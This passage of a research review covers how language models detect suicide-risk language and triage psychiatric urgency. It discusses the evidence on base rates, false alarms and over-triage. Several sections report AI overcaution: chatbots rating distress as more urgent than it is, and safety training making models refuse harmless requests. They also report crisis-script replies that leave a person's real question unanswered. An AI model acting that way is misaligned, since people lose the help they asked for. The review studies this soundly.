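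A test of now-outdated models shows why overall accuracy can mislead. In *MHDash*, Zhang, Mohawk and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to turn posts labelled by experts into 1,000 conversations between a user and a supporter. They tested eight models from 2024 or earlier on 150 of the conversations. The most accurate, a small classifier called RoBERTa, identified the type of concern 77% of the time but missed every suicide attempt and every severe case. It could score well because 57% of the conversations had nothing to do with suicide.

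GPT-4o identified the type of concern only 32% of the time. It recognised every severe case, but the test included fewer than ten, so this is weak evidence. The large language models did worse on moderate risk, misrating between 44% and 78% of cases.

### Why models confuse neighbouring levels

Most severity errors are small. In Krishnan and colleagues' test, Haiku was within one level of the psychiatrist 89% of the time, though random guessing on the four-level scale would be that close 59% of the time. But the same pattern appears on longer scales. Patil, Tao and Gedhu (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Reasoning for Suicide Screening with the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale*, had five language models rate about 1,200 short posts from r/SuicideWatch from 0, for no connection with suicide, to 6, for an attempt or preparation. Claude 3 Sonnet, long since superseded, was the most accurate at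 73%. For all five models, most wrong ratings were one level off.

Neighbouring levels of the C-SSRS often differ by one fact that the post doesn't include. Between levels 3 and 4, that fact is whether the person intends to act on their suicidal thoughts. A person may write only that they can't stop thinking about suicide, so both the clinician and the model have to guess. Patil and colleagues found that models confused these two levels especially often.

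The timing of an event can cause similar confusion. One writer described an attempt from the previous year. Three models rated the post 6, while LLaMA rated it 5 and Gemini 4. Gemini identified the attempt but gave a lower rating because it found no current preparation. That rating was wrong under Patil and colleagues' instructions, which put any past attempt at level 6. It made some clinical sense, though, because under the clinical screening rules an attempt more than three months ago does not by itself make someone high risk.

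Researchers also define the categories of suicidal ideation differently. Byun and colleagues count C-SSRS levels 1 to 3 as passive ideation, although the original scale treats any thought of killing oneself as active. One post they used came from an 18-year-old who had become homeless and wasn't sure whether they would end their life. The clinicians labelled this as passive ideation. GPT-5 labelled it as active and lost marks, although its answer fits the original scale.

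Even clinicians who use identical definitions disagree about borderline posts. When three psychiatrists independently rated 20 of Krishnan and colleagues' posts, each pair disagreed about two or three, always by one level, so no model can agree with all three psychiatrists on every post.

A one-level error can still lead to the wrong kind of help, because level 3 counts as moderate risk and level 4 as high risk.

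### Jokes, quotations and worried friends

A post can also contain suicidal words that don't describe the writer's state of mind. Take three invented posts:

> Second all-nighter this week. If she adds one more reading to the list I'm going to kill myself lol

> "I don't want to be here any more." Third time I've read that chapter and I still cry.

> My flatmate said she'd be better off dead. I'm sitting outside her room. What should I say to her?

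The first writer is exaggerating about coursework, the second is quoting a character in a novel, and the third is worried about someone else. A classifier that relies mainly on individual words could flag all three as suicidal.

The third post is difficult because researchers disagree about how to label it. If it appeared on r/SuicideWatch, Song and colleagues' method would label it as suicidal. Krishnan and colleagues would place it at their lowest level, and Byun and colleagues would label it as no crisis, because they consider only what happens to the person posting. The same model output could therefore count as correct in one study and as a false alarm in another. None of these labels reflects the writer's need for advice on how to help the flatmate.

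Earlier or later messages often show what someone meant. In *SuiChat-CN*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 20 public Chinese Telegram groups about suicide. In one conversation, a member used the words "die" and "suicide", and a friend's reply showed that the member had just lost a game. Experts judged the member to be at low risk. The researchers divided the chats into 13,312 short conversations and sorted them into six categories, from irrelevant talk to encouraging others to die by suicide. They then tested more than 40 language models.

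Given a few labelled examples, the best model, Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct, reached a macro F1 of 77.3%. Its score fell to 74.2% when the researchers hid suicide-related words, and to 71.3% when they showed it the suspicious message without the rest of the conversation. GPT-5 fell from 72.0% to 69.2% without the conversation. These drops from removing context are modest, though the researchers call context essential, and GLM-5.1 did slightly better without it. Context mattered more after further training on the chats. A trained version of Qwen3-32B scored 84.2% with the full conversation and 74.9% without it.

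These scores may somewhat overstate how well the models perform. As part of the labelling, 17 language models voted on 11,189 conversations, and the researchers excluded the 36% without a two-thirds consensus, which were probably among the hardest to judge. All the groups were also about suicide, so the test is weak evidence of how models would perform on a site where "I want to die" is usually a joke. Context also matters for catching real risk, because some people only hint at what they mean.

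### New platforms and new languages

A classifier learns how people on one site express themselves, and some of this doesn't apply on other sites. Pall and Yadav (2026), in *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*, trained four small models to sort posts into depression, anxiety, stress or none of these. The AUC was about 0.98 on new posts from the same collection. For the three models that had not already been trained on the Reddit test data, the AUC fell to between 0.64 and 0.69 on Reddit and to about 0.60 on Twitter.

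Posts in the original collection averaged 118 words, compared with about 14 on Reddit and 19 on Twitter. For most combinations of model and condition, the ten words that most influenced the model on one platform did not overlap with the ten on another.

The models' confidence did not fall in line with their accuracy. In the original collection, their stated confidence differed from their actual accuracy by about 6 percentage points on average. On Twitter the difference was more than 50 points. A threshold that works well on one site could therefore flag far too many or too few people on another. Adjusting the confidence scores with a sample of labelled posts from the new site mostly corrected the mismatch, but it did not help the models tell the cases apart. Further training on the same samples, 625 Reddit posts or 286 tweets, raised the AUC by an average of 0.216.

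The study overstates how much of the drop was due to the platform, because the labels changed as well. For Reddit and Twitter, Pall and Yadav used existing emotion labels, and counted sadness as depression and anger as stress. Sadness is not depression, so even a good model would have scored lower. The models were also much smaller and older than current chatbots, and none of the posts had labels for suicide. We can reasonably expect some drop on a new platform, but we can't use these figures to estimate how large it would be when a modern model is used to detect suicidal language.

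Changing the language causes similar problems, because idioms for despair differ and a phrase that is alarming in one language may be routine in another. In *Large Language Models for Mental Health*, Raihan, Puspo and colleagues (2026) tested models from 2024 and early 2025 on posts about suicidal ideation in four languages. With its best prompt, GPT-4o scored an F1 of 0.94 in Portuguese, 0.91 in Thai, 0.89 in Arabic and 0.84 in Spanish. The posts and labels came from different research teams, so these scores don't show which language is hardest.

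The researchers then used software to translate the posts into English and back. GPT-4o's score fell by 0.07 in all four languages. This matters for any service that translates posts before checking them, since translation can remove the wording that showed what the writer meant. Small models scored poorly even on the original posts. Ministral, with 8 billion parameters, scored 0.21 in Spanish with the kind of prompt that worked best for GPT-4o.

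Training on local examples can help here too. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) covers telephone calls, not posts, and compares Arabic and English language models. Before training on such calls, the main Arabic model found 12.8% of the at-risk calls and the main English model found 38.5%. After training, they found 74.4% and 76.9%, so each still missed about a quarter. The two models differed in more than language, so Arabic alone may not explain the initial gap.

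## Why rare events produce many false alarms

Researchers usually test suicide detectors on collections in which posts about suicide are common. Such posts are rare on a live platform, and this difference alone can make most of the alarms false, even for a model with excellent test scores. The model may be no more likely to misjudge a given post, but there are now hundreds or thousands of harmless posts for every worrying one. If it wrongly flags even a small share of the harmless posts, the false alarms can outnumber the real cases.

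### From error rates to precision

The invented model from earlier had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and about 67% of its flags were right. One post in five came from someone at risk. This share of at-risk cases among all the cases examined is called the base rate.

If the same model screens 20,000 posts, of which 200 (1%) come from people at risk, it flags 80% of those 200, or 160. It also wrongly flags 10% of the other 19,800, or 1,980. Only 160 of its 2,140 flags are right, so precision falls to 7.5%, although sensitivity and specificity haven't changed.

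Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability in light of new evidence, gives the answer for any base rate. Here the evidence is a flag, and we want the probability that the flagged case is truly at risk. To find it, take the share of all cases that the model flags correctly and divide it by the share that it flags at all:

> precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

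The false-positive rate (1 − specificity) is the share of harmless cases that the model flags by mistake. For rare events, about half the flags are right when the false-positive rate equals sensitivity multiplied by the base rate. For example, when one post in 1,000 comes from someone at risk, a model that finds 80% of those posts will produce mostly false alarms if it also flags more than about one in 1,250 harmless posts.

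### What adolescents type on their phones

In *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents*, Bloom, Treves and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in everyday text. Participants installed an app that recorded what they typed, including messages and web searches. Staff read 171,468 entries from 22 adolescents in two groups at elevated risk of suicide. They judged 749 entries (0.44%) to be suicide-related, counting any reference to suicide, including jokes.

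The researchers gave the same entries to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, with short instructions and eight labelled examples. It found 86% of the suicide-related entries, but only 36% of its flags were correct, or roughly 640 correct flags and 1,150 wrong ones. The model wrongly flagged only about 0.7% of the 170,719 entries that were not suicide-related, so its specificity was above 99%.

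Even such a low error rate can produce many false alarms for one person. In a study that followed each participant for six months, the 208 adolescents in one of the higher-risk groups typed 2.14 million entries, an average of about 10,300 each. At the same false-positive rate, the model would have wrongly flagged the average participant in that group about 70 times.

The study also included 30 younger participants, aged 8 to 16, with less severe suicidal thoughts and behaviour. Only 34 of their 54,221 entries (0.06%) were suicide-related. The researchers did not run GPT-4o mini on these entries, so the right-hand column below is calculated by assuming the same error rates.

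| | Higher-risk group (tested) | Lower-risk group (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide-related entries | 749 of 171,468 | 34 of 54,221 |
| Correct flags | about 640 | about 29 |
| Wrong flags | about 1,150 | about 360 |
| Precision | 36% | about 7% |

The true figure might have been better than 7%. When the researchers tested a word list on both groups, its F1 score fell from 0.68 to 0.40, a smaller drop than the fall to about 0.27 expected from the same calculation. On the other hand, nearly half of the "lower-risk" participants had a history of active suicidal thoughts or a suicide attempt, so suicide-related entries may be even rarer among young people in general.

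A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o mini. But its false-positive rate would have to be about a twelfth of GPT-4o mini's for half of its flags in the lower-risk group to be correct, assuming it still found 86% of the suicide-related entries.

### A word list that beat the model

The word list and the model both found 86% of suicide-related entries in the higher-risk group, but 57% of the list's flags were right, compared with 36% of the model's. The list therefore raised about 490 false alarms, compared with about 1,150 for the model. The researchers had adapted the list to adolescents' writing by adding slang and deliberate misspellings, and had replaced some single words that have harmless meanings with longer phrases.

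The comparison favored the word list, which the researchers had refined on 12,000 entries from one of the same groups, while GPT-4o mini had only its instructions and eight examples. Two older word lists that weren't designed for young people's phones did worse than the model. The results are good evidence that adapting a tool to its setting reduces false alarms, but weak evidence that word lists are generally better than language models.

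### Correct flags that aren't warnings

In this study, a flag can be correct even if it doesn't identify anyone in danger. Staff read all 8,247 entries that the word list flagged in the group of 208 adolescents. They judged 53% to be suicide-related and sorted those by the person and time they referred to and by whether the writer was serious.

An estimated 20.2% of the suicide-related entries were jokes or hyperbole. Only 14.5% expressed authentic, current, first-person active ideation or behaviour, including requests for help. Other entries described passive ideation or past events, offered support to a friend, or mentioned a celebrity or a film. If we combine the two results, only about one flag in 13 came from an adolescent seriously describing their own current active suicidal thoughts or behaviour. This figure is approximate because the 14.5% is an average that accounts for some participants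 writing far more than others.

Staff labelled a statement "authentic" if they didn't think the writer was joking, which was not a clinical judgement of risk. The odds of authentic, current statements of this kind were about 3.3 times as high among adolescents with a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour as among those without one, while jokes were about equally frequent in both groups. But Bloom and colleagues warn that some jokes may signal vulnerability, and that nobody yet knows which kinds of suicidal language, if any, predict a crisis in the following days.

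### Checking the flags a second time

One way to reduce false alarms is to run every post through a quick filter and then examine only the posts it flags. Precision improves because the second check covers a smaller set of posts with a much higher base rate of suicide risk.

Bloom and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to review the word list's 8,247 flags and pick out authentic, current, first-person statements. The prompt included up to 100 other entries that the same person had typed within an hour of the flagged one. The model found 65% of the statements that staff had identified, and 34% of its selections were right. That is about four times the one-in-13 rate among the original flags, but about two selections were still wrong for every right one. For example, the model had trouble telling "missed the bus kms" from "thinking about kms", where "kms" is short for "kill myself".

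A second check can only remove flags, so it cannot recover real cases the first stage missed, and it loses some more. If the word list caught authentic statements as often as other suicide-related entries, the two stages together would find about 56% of them (86% of 65%). As with a threshold, the right balance between false alarms and missed cases depends on how much harm each does.

### How rare is suicide-risk language?

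OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that, in a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimates that about 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent.

Those small shares apply to a very large number of people. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week but gives no newer rate. If the 2025 rate still held, about 1.35 million people a week would show explicit signs of planning or intent.

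OpenAI cautions that because these conversations are so rare, small differences in how it measures them can change the figures considerably. Suppose that one message in 2,000 (0.05%) contains signs of suicidal thinking, and that a detector finds every one. If it also flags one in 2,000 harmless messages, its count will be about twice the true number. OpenAI compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. "To get useful recall, we have to tolerate some false positives", the company writes. Its post doesn't report how precise its own detection is, so we can't tell how far off the 0.15% figure might be.

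A newer study covers mental health in general, not suicide. In *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from a public collection. They classified 0.21% as a real person explicitly seeking help with a psychological problem, while 4.90%, or 23 times as many, touched on mental health at least in passing.

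Classification errors add to the uncertainty. McBain and colleagues checked their classifier against human readers on 370 conversations and found a specificity of 95%, meaning that it wrongly flagged 5% of the conversations that should not have been flagged. At that rate, it would produce about 30,000 wrong flags across the whole collection, about as many as the 30,394 conversations counted under the broad definition. The classifier was probably more accurate on the full collection, since otherwise almost none of the 30,394 would be genuine. But a sample of 370 is too small to show how many of them were false alarms.

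A base rate also depends on the unit that researchers count. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* cites an official US figure that 5.2% of adults reported serious thoughts of suicide. That is about 35 times OpenAI's weekly rate of 0.15%. The two figures are compatible because many people with such thoughts don't tell a chatbot about them in any particular week, and OpenAI counts only explicit signs of planning or intent. To predict its number of false alarms, a platform needs a base rate for the unit its software flags, whether that is a message, a conversation or a person.

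### Why balanced tests flatter a model

Many research collections contain about as many suicidal posts as non-suicidal ones. *Beyond Semantics* (2026), for example, uses 980 posts labelled as suicidal and 915 labelled as non-suicidal. This balance makes it easier to train classifiers and compare their scores. With an even split, a model that finds 90% of suicidal posts and wrongly flags 10% of the others has a precision of 90%, meaning that 90% of the posts it flags are suicidal. In a feed where one post in 1,000 is suicidal, the same model's precision would be below 1%.

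Song and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini on their evenly split Reddit posts. Their results imply that about 93% of its flags were right when they told it to judge like a balanced expert. On the adolescents' phones, 36% of its flags were right, even though it flagged only about 0.7% of harmless texts there, compared with about 6% on Reddit. A larger share of its flags were wrong on the phones only because harmless texts were so much more common there.

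Song and colleagues' best system had a precision of about 98% on the Reddit posts. If its error rates stayed the same but the base rate fell to 0.44%, as in the phone study, only about 17% of its flags would be correct.

Such a conversion is only a rough guide, because error rates also change with the material. GPT-4o mini's error rates on Reddit predict a precision of about 6% on the phone entries, but the actual figure was 36%. Most phone entries are probably easy to recognise as harmless, whereas a long, unhappy post can look like a suicidal one. The two studies also counted different things as suicidal. We can expect precision to fall when a model moves from a balanced test to a live feed, but we can only measure how far by testing it on that feed.

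*Reading Between the Signs* (Blum, Liscio and colleagues, 2025) tested a model on an unbalanced group of users from the Dutch youth forum De Kindertelefoon. The model tried to predict which users would later post about their own suicidal thoughts or behaviour, using only what each user had written or replied to before any such post. Of 7,540 users, 284 (just under 4%) went on to write one.

The model identified 71% of the 284 cases, but only 10% of its predictions were right, with about 200 correct and 1,800 wrong. It did better than random guessing, which would have been right about 4% of the time, but a moderator who acted on its predictions would usually have been wrong. Some of the 284 cases may also be mistakes, because a second classifier had labelled the forum's posts. The researchers had tested that classifier on a set in which 28% of posts were suicidal, a much larger share than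 on the forum as a whole.

Researchers can measure precision under realistic conditions without labelling millions of posts. Krishnan and colleagues, whose 516 posts all came from a suicide forum, warn against using their results to predict how many alerts a platform would receive or how many would be right. They are building a new collection that adds ordinary Reddit posts and records how likely each post was to be selected. They can use those probabilities to weight the posts and estimate how a model would perform at the site's true base rate. They also want to measure precision for a fixed number of alerts. For example, if a platform's staff can read 500 flagged posts a day, the useful figure is how many of those 500 come from people who need help.

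## Over-triage: rating distress as more urgent than it is

A model that rightly flags a post can still rate it as too urgent. It might tell someone to go to hospital tonight when they could safely wait a week for an appointment. This can frighten them and take the place of the advice they asked for. Two studies of psychological distress found that models tend to overrate urgency. A few other tests found the opposite, usually with older models or a different kind of task.

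### Distressed posts on Reddit

In *Assessing the accuracy and consistency of large language models*, Settanni, Quilghini and Marengo (2025) compared three models with trained clinicians on 425 Italian-language Reddit posts expressing psychological distress. The clinicians and the models rated how urgently each writer needed help, using an adapted version of the Mental Health Triage Scale, which psychiatric services use for screening. The researchers gave the models no example ratings and tried both plain instructions and instructions to take the role of a clinician.

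The models consistently rated posts as more urgent than the clinicians did. GPT-4o classified the posts best. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had high sensitivity but raised more false alarms, while Gemini 1.5 Pro was more balanced but generally less accurate. Newer models have since replaced all three, so their ranking matters less now than their tendency to overrate urgency.

Despite those errors, the models' ratings correlated moderately to strongly with the clinicians' ratings. A correlation measures whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together. If a model rated every post one level higher than a clinician did, the correlation would be perfect even though every rating was wrong. A model can therefore be good at judging which of two people needs help sooner and still overstate how soon both need it.

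### Fifteen chatbots and four levels of urgency

In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a wider range of problems. With help from GPT-5.4, they wrote 112 psychiatric cases covering 28 combinations of a condition and a type of risk, such as depression with self-neglect. Each combination had one case at each of four levels of urgency. Another model turned each case into a message from the person affected or from someone worried about them. Each chatbot read the message and chose an urgency level without asking any questions.

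| Correct level | Rated correctly | Rated too urgent | Rated not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-care or routine appointment | 46% | 54% | not possible |
| Assessment within a week | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| Assessment within 24–48 hours | 52% | 48% | 0% |
| Emergency care now | 94% | not possible | 6% |

In 763 of their 786 errors, the chatbots rated the case as more urgent than it was. Accuracy was lowest, at 19.6%, for people who needed an assessment within a week, and four chatbots got every one of those cases wrong. In the other 23 errors, the chatbots under-triaged emergencies (5.5% of 415) by recommending an assessment within 24–48 hours. In many of these answers, the chatbot recognised that the person was getting much worse but treated the absence of active suicidal intent or violence as a reason to wait.

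About 95% of the errors were only one level off. If the student who sometimes wishes not to wake up needed an assessment within a week, a typical error would be to recommend one within two days. But the level above "within 24–48 hours" is the emergency department, and in roughly 200 of the 763 over-triage errors, a model sent someone there who could have waited a day or two.

The test had equal numbers of cases at each level. On a real forum, where emergencies are rare, the same error rates would make over-triage an even larger majority of the errors.

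Most of the 15 chatbots came out between March 2025 and March 2026. Their developers have since released stronger ones, but newer models don't necessarily over-triage less. In four comparisons between an older and a newer model from the same family, overall accuracy rose by 25 percentage points for Gemini Pro and 7 for Grok, but fell by 5 for Claude Sonnet and 3 for GPT-5.

### Ordering cases and placing thresholds

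To triage cases into four levels, a model has to rank them from least to most urgent and set the three thresholds between levels. These are separate abilities, so a model can rank cases correctly and still rate many people one level too high if its thresholds are too low.

Weilnhammer and colleagues found that the chatbots ranked the cases similarly by urgency and differed mainly in where they set the thresholds between urgency levels. GPT-5.4 recognised all 28 emergencies but only 11 of the 28 routine cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised 26 of the routine cases and missed one emergency. Across all 15 chatbots, those that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more (rank correlation −0.73).

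If the order is right, changing the labels afterwards can correct some of the errors. Take an invented chatbot that makes the same mistakes every time:

| Correct level | Chatbot's rating | Rating after relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | Within a week | Routine |
| Within a week | Within 24–48 hours | Within a week |
| Within 24–48 hours | Emergency | Emergency |
| Emergency | Emergency | Emergency |

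With equal numbers of cases at each level, relabelling raises this chatbot's accuracy from 25% to 75% without missing any emergencies. But people who need an assessment within 24–48 hours still get the wrong rating, because the chatbot gave them the same label as the emergencies and relabelling can't separate the two groups.

The researchers worked out a rule of this kind for each real chatbot, using its answers to one set of messages. They then applied the rules unchanged to its answers to a second set of messages, written by a different model. Accuracy improved, and the chatbots missed no more emergencies than before. This is good evidence that badly placed thresholds cause much of the over-triage. It doesn't show that the rules would work for new people, because both sets of messages described the same 112 cases.

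Relabelling also has limits that the overall accuracy doesn't show. GPT-5.4 rated 21 of the 28 "within 24–48 hours" cases as emergencies, and a relabelling rule can't separate those from real emergencies. A rule that changed "within 24–48 hours" to "within a week" would also leave people with missed emergencies waiting longer, because the chatbots had rated all 23 of those cases as "within 24–48 hours".

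### Synthetic cases and divided clinicians

The messages in this test were unlike most social media posts. Half of them were longer than 564 words, and each ended with a question about whether the person needed medical help and how soon. The student, by contrast, was asking about an extension. A question about medical urgency might make a model more likely to look for danger, so the test may overstate how often models would over-triage ordinary posts.

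Weilnhammer and colleagues also tested whether their results depended on which model wrote the messages or on making the chatbots choose from a list of four levels. Average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point when GPT-5.4 wrote the messages instead of Claude Opus 4.6, though people in distress may write differently from both models. When the researchers removed the four levels from the instructions and asked for one sentence of advice, the chatbots still over-triaged 39.6% of the cases, compared with about 46% in the main test, and under-triaged 1.4%. Having to choose from a list therefore doesn't fully explain the over-triage.

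Each message also contained every fact needed to choose the right level, including reassuring ones, so the test can't show whether a chatbot would notice missing important information or ask for it. People rarely include all these facts in a post.

The hardest problem is deciding what the right level is. Fifty clinicians rated the cases, with five to eight ratings for each. Two clinicians who rated the same case chose the same level 63% of the time, but some of that agreement would happen by chance. Fleiss' kappa measures how far the agreement among several raters exceeds chance:

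> kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 if raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. Chance agreement here was about 26%, so kappa was (0.63 − 0.26) ÷ (1 − 0.26), or 0.50. This is usually considered moderate agreement.

A chatbot and a clinician chose the same level 58% of the time, only five percentage points less often than two clinicians did. The low accuracy scores therefore exaggerate how far the chatbots were from ordinary clinical opinion. But disagreement among clinicians doesn't explain why the chatbots tended to overrate urgency, because they still did so when the researchers used the clinicians' consensus as the correct answer. They also missed slightly more emergencies by this standard, at 8.1%.

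The 19.6% figure for "within a week" is the least certain, because at least three-quarters of the clinicians agreed on that level for only six cases. The chatbots were least accurate on those cases too, but six is a small sample. The clinicians were also an imperfect standard for psychiatric urgency. Only one was recorded as a psychiatrist, most had no specific specialty on record, and they spent an average of less than two minutes on each case.

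### ChatGPT Health and the missed emergencies

A widely reported result seems to contradict all this. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (January 2026), Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues found that OpenAI's consumer health tool under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies. They used 60 cases written by clinicians, mostly about physical illness, and varied details such as the patient's race and sex to produce 960 responses. Three doctors set the correct level of care for each case, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department.

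The 51.6% under-triage rate represents 33 of 64 responses, all about two non-psychiatric emergencies, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate test on four textbook emergencies, including stroke, none of ChatGPT Health's 128 responses under-triaged the emergency. In one case about suicidal thoughts, the doctors accepted either an assessment within 24–48 hours or emergency care, and ChatGPT Health chose the less urgent option in all 32 responses.

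ChatGPT Health also over-triaged 64.8% of the non-urgent cases, mostly by one level. It was most accurate in the middle of the scale, where the 15 chatbots were least accurate. The two tests defined the middle levels differently, which may explain part of the difference. For example, the second-lowest level meant seeing a doctor within weeks in the ChatGPT Health test but within one week in the psychiatric test.

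The way researchers ask for an answer can also change the under-triage rate. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the 60 cases to six other models. On the same two emergencies, the models' under-triage rate varied with the format:

- 17% with the original prompt, which required the model to choose one of four letters;
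- 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases as ordinary patient messages and let the models answer freely;
- 21% when the models had to answer those same rewritten messages with a single letter.

None of the free answers that counted as under-triage told the patient to wait longer than 48 hours. Most advised care the same day, often with instructions to go to the emergency department if a symptom or measurement got worse. Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also served as judges. They had to assign this advice a single level and chose "within 24–48 hours". A doctor who reviewed a sample of the answers also disagreed with the original study's judgment that the asthma case had to be an emergency.

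Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, so we can't tell how much of its 51.6% came from the format. The original test of the product used the letter format, which produced the lowest rate in the other six models. The figure is a good reason to check how the product handles asthma and diabetes, but it is weak evidence about how models triage people in emotional distress.

### Older models that rated risk too low

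Models have erred in the opposite direction in mental health tests as well. Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings*, used 100 chat transcripts from krisenchat, a German crisis service for young people, all from girls and young women seeking help for themselves. Four trained counsellors checked each transcript for 16 risk factors, such as hopelessness or a suicide plan, and the total score placed the person at low, moderate, high or very high risk. Mixtral-8x7B, an older and fairly small open model, did the same.

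Without examples to follow, the model identified only 5% of the high-risk cases and 6% of the very-high-risk ones. Very high was the top level, so the very-high-risk cases it missed must have been rated too low. It also rated about half of all cases above low risk as low. The scoring method helps explain these low ratings, because each risk factor the model missed reduced the total score. The model seldom reported a factor that was absent, but it missed many that were present, including nearly all the suicide plans, which counted three times as much as most other factors.

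Adding examples to the prompt made the model rate more low-risk people too high. At the most consistent setting, the share of low-risk cases it rated correctly fell from 93% to 50%. It now recognised 48% of the high-risk cases and 31% of the very-high-risk ones, so it still rated most of the very-high-risk people too low. A model that ordered the cases well would not make both errors so often, so this was more than a change of thresholds. The scale also adds up risk factors, including past ones, and does not directly measure how soon someone needs care.

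*Evaluating of BERT-based and Large Language Mod for Suicide Detection*, a systematic review, describes similar differences between early OpenAI models. GPT-3.5 rated suicide risk in written cases lower than mental health professionals did. GPT-4 closely matched the professionals on the risk of an attempt but overestimated suicidal thoughts. On a different task, GPT-3.5 flagged too much: when another team asked it to detect suicidal posts on Reddit, it found all of them, but 43% of the posts it flagged were not suicidal.

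*Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment* (Vowels, Vohra and colleagues, 2026) turned 52 people's accounts of past suicidality or self-harm into written cases, then had GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet rate the severity of each on a four-point scale. GPT-4 agreed with the person's own rating of the highest risk they had faced in 80% of cases, and Claude in 78%. The researchers didn't report whether the other ratings were too high or too low, so the study doesn't show whether the models tended to over-triage. Both models are older, and no clinicians rated the cases.

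### Possible causes

Weilnhammer and colleagues suggest that models may over-triage because of their training text. Written accounts of mental illness often describe someone getting worse, so a model could learn to treat early signs of distress as the start of a crisis. They also suggest that safety training may contribute. Developers train models to be careful with sensitive subjects, and earlier research has found that this can make a model refuse harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. Similar caution in triage would catch more emergencies but also send more people to urgent care unnecessarily.

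The researchers present both ideas as speculation and tested neither. They could test the second by giving a model the same cases before and after its safety training. If the model ranked the cases in the same order but gave them higher ratings, the training would have lowered its thresholds.

Missing context may also cause over-triage, though researchers have tested this mainly on physical illness. Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote each case with and without objective findings, such as test results. ChatGPT Health over-triaged 95.3% of the non-urgent cases without the findings and 34.4% with them. A normal result can rule out a serious illness, so it makes sense that a model would rate cases as more urgent without one.

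The six other models showed a different pattern across the full range of urgency. When they answered freely, leaving out the objective findings raised the number of ratings that were too urgent from 76 to 94 out of 720, and the number that were not urgent enough from 34 to 103. Missing information can therefore cause either error, depending on whether the missing fact would have been reassuring or alarming. In a post about distress, that fact might be that the writer has no intention of acting on a suicidal thought, or that they have a plan. Missing context also can't explain why the 15 chatbots over-triaged, because every message they received included all the relevant facts.

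A model's prompt can also change its thresholds, as it did when Song and colleagues changed GPT-5's prompt. In a small additional test, Fraile Navarro and colleagues told models to consider separately how serious a condition might be and how soon the person needed care. With these instructions, GPT-5.3 Instant reached 90.0% accuracy, the highest in their study. The distinction matters in mental health because someone can have severe depression for months without needing emergency care.

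In the same test, two Claude models were slightly less accurate when they reasoned at length before answering, mainly because they over-triaged more of the cases without objective findings. The differences were only 2 to 5 percentage points and came from a single run, so the researchers treat the link between longer reasoning and over-triage as a hypothesis.

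## What a false alarm does to someone who wants practical advice

A model that mistakes ordinary distress for a crisis may leave the person's actual question unanswered. Take another invented post:

> My company laid me off in March and I'm three weeks behind on rent. I'm drowning. How do I ask my landlord for more time without making things worse?

"Drowning" is an everyday way of saying that problems are piling up faster than someone can deal with them. The writer doesn't mention a wish to be dead or any thought of suicide. They may have such thoughts without saying so, but they ask for help with a difficult conversation, and they need it soon.

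### Four possible replies

A reply that only followed a crisis script would express concern, tell the writer they are not alone and give a crisis line number. This could help if the writer were suicidal and willing to call. But it wouldn't help with the rent, and because it would contain no questions, it wouldn't reveal whether the writer is in danger.

A reply with only practical advice would suggest contacting the landlord before the next payment is due, explaining the job loss in a sentence or two, offering part of the rent now with a date for the rest, and getting any agreement in writing. This would give a writer worried only about the rent everything they asked for, but it would not invite a writer who is also having suicidal thoughts to mention them.

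The model could give the same advice and then ask one question: "You said you're drowning. Is that mostly the money, or have you also been having thoughts of suicide?" The question makes the subject easier to raise, but it only helps if someone reads the answer and responds. That is simple in a private chat, but under a public post the landlord or a future employer might see the answer, so inviting a private message would be better.

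Finally, the model could give the advice and add a hotline number. The writer can ignore the number, so it does little harm. But they have to guess whether it is standard text or a judgement about them, and the number does nothing to establish whether they are at risk.

| Reply | Answers the landlord question | Gives a crisis contact | Asks about suicide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis script alone | No | Yes | No |
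| Advice alone | Yes | No | No |
| Advice and one question | Yes | If the answer calls for it | Yes |
| Advice and a hotline number | Yes | Yes | No |

The evidence below comes from similar situations, mainly ones in which a chatbot refused to continue or brought up a crisis line when the person wanted something else. None of the studies compared these four replies directly.

### What users and clinicians think of refusals

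Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, surveyed 32 people who used language models for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, all in the United States, and interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. They defined a refusal as any reply that fails to engage with a request in the way the person expects from the context. A crisis script in answer to a question about rent fits this definition, even without the words "I can't help with that".

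Thirteen of the 32 users had experienced a refusal. The survey asked people to rate example refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. The professionals' average was 4.07 and the users' was 3.64, both close to the neutral midpoint of 4. Respondents expected the effects to be worse in the first few hours (3.49) than over days or months (4.07).

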